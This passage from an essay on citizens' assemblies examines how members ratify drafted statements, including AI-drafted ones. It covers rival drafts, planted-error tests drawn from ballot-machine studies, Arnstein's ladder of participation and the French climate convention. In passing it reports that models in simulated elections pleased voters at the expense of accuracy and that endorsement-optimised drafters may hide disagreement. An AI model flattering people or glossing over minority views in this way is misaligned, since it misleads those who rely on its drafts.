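Such a list reveals omissions, but a resident may still not realise that the drafter could have emphasised the same points differently, which a second draft would show her. Suppose two drafters work independently from the same forty opinions. One opens with turnout, and the other with the worry about pressure from parents and teachers. Only the second mentions politics lessons. The organisers list the points that appear in just one draft, residents choose between the drafts, and then they vote on whether to add each listed point to the winning draft. Without that last vote, a resident who preferred the first draft's framing would have to give up the point about politics lessons.

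A second draft helps more with omissions when the drafters are more different. If each has a 40% chance of leaving out a minority's point and they err independently, the chance that both will is only 16%. But if the second drafter omits the point in 80% of the cases where the first does, that chance is 32%, only slightly better than the 40% with one draft.

Language models may well resemble the second pair, because all the models Zhu and colleagues tested covered minority opinions less well. A human drafter, or a few members with a different view, would probably add more than a second model. The rewordings in Zaghouani's design would add less, because they change only the phrasing and keep the same source links.

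A choice of drafts can also make a narrow selection look broad. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, that three ready-made scenarios offered by an AI tool may look distinct but all fall short of what participants would have imagined without them. Human organisers face a similar problem. According to CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), giving members policy options from above can produce policy-relevant proposals but restricts their ability to bring their own ideas.

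Competition between drafters might also make the texts worse, because it gives each drafter a reason to please residents at the expense of accuracy. The models in El and Zou's simulated elections did something similar with voters.

A model can easily write a second draft, but members have to read it. This is manageable for a five-paragraph statement. At the convention on children's time, a second version of everything would have halved the already short time members had to read each text. With a long report, members may only have time for rival versions of a few proposals, like the two on homework.

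No published experiment appears to have tested whether people catch more omissions when they see two drafts than when they see one. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments compared human and AI statements, but the researchers measured which statement participants preferred.

### Members who write their own report

Members can also write the text themselves. newDemocracy's *Enabling National Initiatives to Take Democracy Beyond Elections* (2018), a handbook it produced with the UN Democracy Fund, advises letting members start from a blank page and publishing their report without edits by facilitators, overseers or officials. The foundation sees rough prose as a sign of authenticity. In evidence to the parliament of New South Wales, it points to a 2013 report on Sydney's nightlife that 43 citizens wrote this way.

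Members split into small groups to draft different recommendations, writing bullet points under headings for the recommendation, the reasons and the evidence. The organisers print the drafts for everyone to read between meetings and keep mixing the groups so that a few passionate members don't control a passage. The handbook says that first attempts are usually rough and that a clear report generally takes three rounds of writing. With members' consent, the body that commissioned the report can comment on a draft and explain how it understands each recommendation. At the end, the facilitator goes through the recommendations and asks whether there are any that someone can't live with.

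By then, many members have seen a recommendation change from one version to the next, so they have earlier texts to compare it with. Anyone who distorted a claim would have to get it past the people who wrote the original. But starting from a blank page doesn't prevent omissions, as the 13 missed ideas at MIT show. Officials may also steer members by commenting that an idea is too expensive, if the members can't check whether that's true. The handbook also tells facilitators to discourage members from treating the final check as a grammar lesson, because the intent is what matters. That saves time, but a member who thinks one word changes the meaning may feel pedantic for saying so.

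Even members who write every word depend on the convener for the question and at least some of the evidence. Under the handbook, the government approves the question, and either the government or an independent body writes a briefing of 50 to 200 pages. Members can ask for their own speakers, which helps, but South Australia's nuclear jurors did that and some still complained that the evidence was one-sided.

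The main drawback is the time required. newDemocracy's *Principles* call for at least 40 hours in person, spread over about six months, which would total at least 1,600 hours for the council's forty residents. The Habermas Machine took about 20 minutes per question, or about 13 hours in total for forty people. The comparison is a little unfair because jurors spend many of their 40 hours learning and talking rather than writing, but the writing also takes time. After a shorter training exercise, newDemocracy (2023) acknowledged that the panel had had little opportunity to refine its recommendations.

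Chwalisz and colleagues argue that some of this effort is worth keeping even if AI could do the work. They compare the skills of deliberation to muscles, which weaken without use. One of their tests is whether people can still do a task once the tool is gone. By that standard, they see little harm in automating transcription or translation. They would also accept a first summary that members then revise, as at an assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg. The 40 people there deliberated in seven languages and received summaries in their own. But they object to software that sorts a group's ideas into themes and hands the result back as "what you said". One facilitator told them that this sorting was "the heart of the process", and others said energy left the room when AI took it over.

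They have little evidence of lasting harm, as they partly concede. They cite an experiment in which people did worse at maths and reading tasks after ten minutes of AI help had ended, but they mostly infer a tool's probable effects from how it works. One of the four authors also runs Dembrane, the company whose software produced the summaries in Esch-sur-Alzette. The argument matters for ratification even if the skills don't fade, because someone who has spent an afternoon sorting forty opinions knows what was in them and is much more likely to notice when a draft leaves something out.

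### Planting mistakes to see who notices

A convener who wants to know how well members check a draft could alter it on purpose and count how many object. No citizens' assembly appears to have tried this. Election researchers have done it with ballot-marking devices, which let people vote by touch screen and then print a paper ballot for them to check.

Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Michigan. They used 13 contests from a recent real election and programmed the machines to change one vote on every printed ballot. The 241 participants thought they were testing how easy the machines were to use. These are some of the results:

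| Help with checking | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6% |
| A sign telling voters to check | 6.7% |
| A poll worker asks whether they have reviewed each selection | 12.9% |
| The same question, plus a written list of whom to vote for | 85.7% |

The last group had only 21 people, who voted for candidates the researchers had chosen, but the difference between the last two rows is still striking. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that general warnings did not change what people did with AI drafts. Reminders seem to do little unless people have something to check the text against.

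Other studies suggest that voters miss changes to their ballots mainly because they don't look. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, conclude that most people can spot an altered ballot but most do not try. Participants in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* had to compare their ballots with a list and made only four errors in 1,440 contests.

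Omissions again seem harder to notice. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study at a real polling place in which half the voters did not inspect their printed ballots and the others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds. When researchers showed people a blank copy of the ballot they had just cast, most did not notice that some contests were wrong or missing.

A ballot should match a voter's choices exactly, but a group statement should differ somewhat from each member's opinion. An assembly that plants errors to test whether members notice them would therefore have to make changes that are clearly wrong, such as reversing a recommendation the group had agreed on or deleting a point many members had made. The result could also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the organisers plant ten errors, and members find six of them along with three real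 ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, members have caught about 60% of them, so the draft originally contained about five real errors and about two remain.

The ethical objection is serious. An assembly asks people to give up their weekends on the understanding that the organisers are honest with them. If the organisers falsify a group's text, its members and the public may reasonably wonder what else they changed. Members may also feel foolish for having missed it. An ethics board approved the ballot study, but the votes its participants cast had no effect.

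Telling members in advance that a draft will contain planted errors removes most of the deception. It would also make them read more carefully than usual, which helps a convener who wants a well-checked text but would lead a researcher to overestimate how much they normally catch. Members might stop looking once they had found a few errors, so the organisers shouldn't reveal how many there are until the check is over.

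If a convener wants to know how members read when they haven't been warned about planted errors, a practice text on another subject would be safer than the real report. Members could agree at the start that some exercises may contain hidden changes, and learn the results the same day. In either version, someone independent of the drafter should keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the vote, so that members don't ratify a sentence the organisers know is false.

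## Whether sign-off gives participants power or only lends legitimacy

Members can check a draft perfectly and still have no power over what the convener does with it. The best-known version of this complaint comes from Sherry Arnstein, a former chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, wrote that participation without a redistribution of power lets officials claim they considered every side while only some sides benefit. She arranged eight kinds of participation on a ladder:

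| Group | Rungs, from the bottom up | The citizens' position |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | They hear, speak and advise, but officials decide |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | They negotiate, hold most of the votes or run the programme |

Tokenism, in her sense, means that citizens have a voice but no way to ensure that officials act on it. On its highest rung, placation, citizens may advise or plan endlessly, but officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. Most citizens' assemblies would probably belong on this rung, since a government decides whether to adopt their recommendations.

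### Signatures, shows of hands and a rewritten application

Several of Arnstein's examples are ratifications. In one, officials ask residents to sign a proposal for a neighbourhood centre that will house doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists. The officials don't mention that the centre, which will cost $2 million a year, will only refer people to the same queues at the same agencies across town, or that the mayor's brother-in-law has the building contract. The residents sign and proudly tell their neighbours that they took part. They have no technical advisers of their own, and they realise what they failed to ask only after the centre opens. Arnstein calls this kind of case almost typical.

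Participants can spot a fault in a plan and still endorse it. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. The plan gave four to the white half of the neighbourhood and two to the black half, and several black representatives pointed this out. A city official answered with a long technical explanation of land costs that most residents clearly did not understand, and the group endorsed the plan. Observers from a federal agency could see that the budget allowed a fairer plan.

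At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, members of a parents' association demanded to know why residents had not helped to draw up the city's application for a planning grant. The official in charge called for a show of hands on each component, starting with a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The votes gave residents little control because they covered only things nobody would oppose, and none addressed the residents' complaint about who wrote the plan.

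Philadelphia's residents did much better. The city showed community leaders an application of more than 400 pages at a hastily called meeting and asked them to endorse it. They refused, and one threatened to organise a protest against the application unless residents got a couple of weeks to review it. The residents wrote a new section on citizen participation, which the city sent to Washington word for word, and a new introduction that replaced a paternalistic description of their neighbourhood. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for staff and expenses. The committee's agency could no longer send a plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences.

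### From the ladder to three questions

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, applied the complaint to AI, calling it "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares this grading to Arnstein's ladder. Consultation is short and episodic, and it can become performative, especially when a city requires a workshop before granting a building permit. For them, participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides.

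Participation as work is the least obvious of these. People who label images or solve CAPTCHAs help improve AI systems, often without knowing it or being paid. Ratification can also be work. Participants' rankings trained the Habermas Machine's reward model, so their votes improved its drafting as well as choosing a text. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent and offering payment. A council should at least tell residents if it wants to train its mediator on their votes.

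Three questions help to judge any sign-off: whether members could refuse the text, whether a refusal would have had consequences for the convener, and whether the text they approved was kept. These questions are more useful than accusations of "tokenism" or "participation-washing", which are easy to make and which a convener can always deny. In Philadelphia the answer to all three was yes, because the city wanted a federal grant and the residents could hurt its application. In the signature example, residents could refuse, but they did not know enough to see why they should.

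If its forty residents voted no, the voting-age council might waste some money and get some bad press, but it could still set whatever policy it liked. Its drafter therefore has less reason to avoid a "no" than Philadelphia's officials had.

Arnstein's ladder needs some adjustment before we use it to judge a citizens' assembly. The residents she wrote about were demanding power over plans for their own neighbourhoods. An assembly's members are a small, unelected sample of the people their proposals would affect, so giving them the last word would take power away from everyone else. An assembly can be advisory without being a sham, but it becomes one if the convener promises more than it intends to deliver, or cites the members' approval for something they did not approve.

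### Why a voice feels fair without influence

Asking participants whether a process was fair won't settle whether sign-off gives them power, because people value having a say even when it cannot change anything. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) ran an experiment in which students received a goal for a piece of work. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterward, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to affect the goal thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

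One explanation is that being asked for an opinion makes people feel like respected members of the group. That is a real benefit, but a council could get decent fairness ratings even if it settled its policy before inviting residents to comment.

The students were dealing with a stranger over a short task, whereas people who work for the same managers for years have time to find out what happens to their suggestions. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) studied what they call pseudo voice, in which managers invite opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who suspected this spoke up less, and their groups had more conflict. This was a survey, so unhappy teams may have been quicker to suspect their managers. But the finding fits the South Korean experiment in which junior members felt worse when an AI relayed their objections and their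 seniors ignored them.

The appearance of influence may therefore satisfy people at first but anger them later. A convener who surveys members as they leave the final session will reach them when they are most satisfied, and would learn more by surveying them again after the government has responded.

### Who governed the climate convention

The French climate convention is a good test of the critique because the president made its members an unusually strong promise and insiders have publicly disagreed about who was in charge.

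A governance committee ran the French convention. Fourniau (2022), who sat on the committee, writes in *Gouverner une Assemblée citoyenne ?* that it combined strategic direction, scientific advice and organisation, which other countries more often divide among several bodies. He argues that the French understood the convention's sovereignty as independence from the government, not as the members' right to run their own proceedings like a parliament.

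The two kinds of independence protect members from different people. A committee that takes no orders from the president can stop him from steering the convention, but it can still steer the convention itself. Thierry Pech, the committee's co-chair, wrote in a 2021 book quoted by Fourniau that it was not self-evident that outsiders should be able to impose their views on the citizens' assembly. Ideally, he wrote, members might have begun by electing a bureau to write the rules and set the agenda. British researchers, also quoted by Fourniau, observe that the organisers chose the working groups' themes and tightly controlled the schedule, but add that without this outside structure the convention "would have failed completely".

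Pierre Ruscassie, a member, made a much harsher charge in *La CCC* (2020), published by the campaign group Attac. He claims that the committee decided everything and had an implicit mission to keep only the proposals that President Macron could accept. His best evidence is how the committee divided the text for voting. The document on financing included a passage about a five-year moratorium on changes to the carbon tax, during which households would learn about the climate emergency. Ruscassie read this as a veiled way to bring back increases in a tax that had set off the Yellow Vest protests. He wanted a separate vote on the passage, but the committee refused. Yet it did split a planned single vote on two other proposals, one on managing jobs and skills and the other on a 28-hour working week, so that the likely defeat of the shorter week would not also defeat the jobs proposal.

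Ruscassie voted against the financing document, which passed by 102 votes to 22 with 18 blank, and then against the whole report, which passed by 134 to 7 with 9 blank. He supported most of what he voted against, and says he could vote no because he knew it would pass. So at least one of the seven "no" votes on the report was a protest about a single passage.

Ruscassie's account shows that the committee had discretion over the ballot and, if he is right, used it inconsistently. It does not show that the committee filtered proposals for the president's benefit, since he names none that it kept from a vote. The convention also adopted several measures that Macron was unlikely to welcome, including higher taxes on dividends and high incomes and a tax on banks' profits from projects that harm the climate. If the committee was trying to spare him embarrassment, it did so poorly, and Ruscassie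 says that Macron's aim largely failed.

Pech and Pisani-Ferry defend the organisers, arguing that a convention needs its own governing body, with varied members and independence from the politicians who commissioned it. They admit that a lot of outside expertise risks giving experts a hold over citizens, but think leaving citizens under-informed would be worse. They also want a law setting out principles that members of the public could enforce against both the government and the organisers. The law is more reassuring than the governing body, because Pech had co-chaired the committee he was defending. Twenty members could get an amendment considered, and letting the same number demand a separate vote would have met Ruscassie's complaint.

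### What became of "sans filtre"

Macron had promised to send the convention's proposals "sans filtre" (without filter) to parliament or a referendum, or to apply them directly by regulation. Pech and Pisani-Ferry believe this promise was one of the main reasons for members' commitment. Only 8% of the original members left or lost their places, and 94% of those who remained at the end had missed at most one of the seven sessions.

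The promise did not guarantee that the proposals would be adopted. A government could keep it to the letter by sending every proposal to parliament, even if parliament rejected them all. Ruscassie predicted something like this in July 2020, when he wrote that the president would be able to say he had passed on the proposals unfiltered while loyal members of parliament amended them.

Some of the filtering happened earlier. On 29 June 2020, eight days after the convention's final vote, Macron accepted 146 of its 149 proposals and refused three. Most of the legislation that followed was in the Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021.

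| What the convention approved | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A 4% levy on dividends above €10 million | The president refused it |
| A speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways | The president refused it |
| A new sentence in the preamble to the constitution | The president refused it |
| A ban on domestic flights where a low-carbon alternative takes less than four hours | The government's bill reduced this to two and a half hours |
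| A commitment on the environment in article 1 of the constitution, by referendum | The two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording |

Members had to accept or reject the financing document whole, but the president could remove its dividend levy. Bundling measures into a single vote constrains only the people voting. If members accepted some measures only to get others, the convener can adopt the ones they conceded and drop the ones they wanted.

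On article 1, the government proposed wording close to the convention's, under which the Republic would "guarantee" the preservation of the environment. The Senate objected to that verb because of its possible legal consequences. Both chambers had to pass the same text before a referendum could take place, so the government gave up in July 2021. In this case the approved text reached parliament largely intact, and elected representatives stopped it, as the constitution entitles them to do. The refused levy and the shortened flight ban are much harder to reconcile with "sans filtre", because parliament had no part in either decision.

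Members met once more in February 2021 to judge the government's response, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account. They were much more positive about citizens' conventions as a way of improving democracy. Eight months earlier, 95% of those voting yes or no had approved their own report. Quoting that figure in support of the eventual law would suggest that members approved of the law, when most were disappointed with it.

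A more modest promise might have served them better. According to Pech and Pisani-Ferry, the Irish government told its second citizens' assembly that it would respond to every recommendation and, for those it accepted, give a timetable for any referendum. The government could still filter the recommendations, but members knew this before they started.

### Objections to machine-made agreement

Some critics would object to an AI mediator even if its statements were left unchanged. Palomo Hernández argues that DeepMind misunderstood Habermas, after whom it named the Habermas Machine. On his reading, Habermas holds that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but their discussion does not fail if they never reach it, and any conclusion stays open to challenge. Because the Habermas Machine always produces a winning statement, a group cannot conclude that its members' positions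 are irreconcilable, which may be the most important thing a convener could learn.

He also objects that participants never have to give another person a reason or answer one. Sætra argues similarly in Communications of the ACM that exchanges between isolated people and a machine are not deliberation. He thinks much of what democracy does happens through the friction of meeting an opponent. He notes that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other, so their agreement could be an "illusion of consensus". An abstract from the Australian Political Studies Association calls the machine "misnamed".

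The criticism that the machine leaves people's preferences unexamined is less convincing, because participants' opinions did change during the experiments. Palomo Hernández attributes these changes to the machine's "imposition" of a possible agreement rather than to argument. "Imposition" is too strong a word, because participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, though the drafts themselves may have persuaded some of them.

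Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is and what idea of rationality it assumes. On the first question, two residents may endorse the same paragraph on the voting age because one has persuaded the other, or because a model has found wording that neither minds. Their votes would look identical, but only in the first case could either resident explain the other's reasons.

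MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's response to the experiments. They suggest that participants may have seen the system as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. If so, some of the approval rested on a mistaken belief that the system was neutral. Cohen and Kugelberg call for research into how such perceptions affect outcomes.

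The designers, Tessler and colleagues, have a partial answer. They take their idea of common ground from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group statement could therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and serve as the agenda for a later negotiation or vote. They also say that people who never meet feel less pressure to please each other and may be more candid. They accept that such a process may build less trust, and leave open how much that affects whether people stand by the result.

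A statement that records disagreement would answer much of Palomo Hernández's objection. Suppose the council's statement said that all 40 residents wanted better politics lessons, 18 wanted a lower voting age and 22 did not. Residents could ratify it without pretending to agree, and the council could not easily present it as support for either policy. The machine could write such a statement, but in the experiments its statements typically said what the group believed. A model that drafts for the highest endorsement may give little space to divisions. The convener would have to ask for the disagreement explicitly and take the numbers from a vote count, since the model could get them wrong.

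### What refusal has achieved

Members of real assemblies do reject and rewrite others' proposals. The 28-hour week got only 35% of the votes at the climate convention, and the convention on children's time turned down one in five of its proposals. These votes show that members can reject ideas from within their own assembly, but refusing the convener is harder, and Arnstein's cases suggest what gives members the strength to do it.

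About fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities achieved significant power-sharing, in all but one because residents angrily demanded it and not on the city's own initiative. In New Haven, one of these cities, residents of the Hill neighbourhood demanded control after the show of hands and a long history of similar treatment. Their own corporation got $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and eleven of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed its plan. These residents had neighbours, organisations and a grievance they could take to Washington. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when citizens' leaders answered to an organised base and could hire and fire their own experts.

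People chosen by lot start with none of this. The French members met seven times, got to know each other and later formed an association to follow up their proposals. Forty residents who deal only with an AI mediator cannot do the same. Keeping participants apart may make them more candid, but then each can refuse only on her own, without knowing whether anyone else will. Sætra's objection is therefore about power as well as the quality of discussion.

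Software could supply some of the missing organisation. Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a design in which objections from a share of active participants, such as 20%, would force a reconsideration of the text. Among forty residents the threshold would be eight, so the nine who wanted politics lessons could trigger a reconsideration without finding each other. Participants can only send a text back, however, while facilitators can veto it outright. Zaghouani also recommends binding contracts on how officials may use the result, and says that nobody should deploy such a system where participants lack genuine influence.

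A rule like this would have most of its effect before anyone used it. If the council announced at the start that eight objections would stop publication, and that it would report the number of objections either way, its drafter would have to look for any omission that might lead eight people to object. The drafter would be under much less pressure if participants could only click "no" privately and the council alone knew the total.

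Conveners also have good reasons to want legitimacy, and a text can gain it by passing a test they do not control. In 2004, the government of British Columbia promised to put its citizens' assembly's plan for a new electoral system to voters. The following year, 57.7% voted in favour, just short of the 60% the government had required. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The assembly's approval helped put before the public a question that politicians had long avoided, but voters who had never attended a session still had to be convinced.
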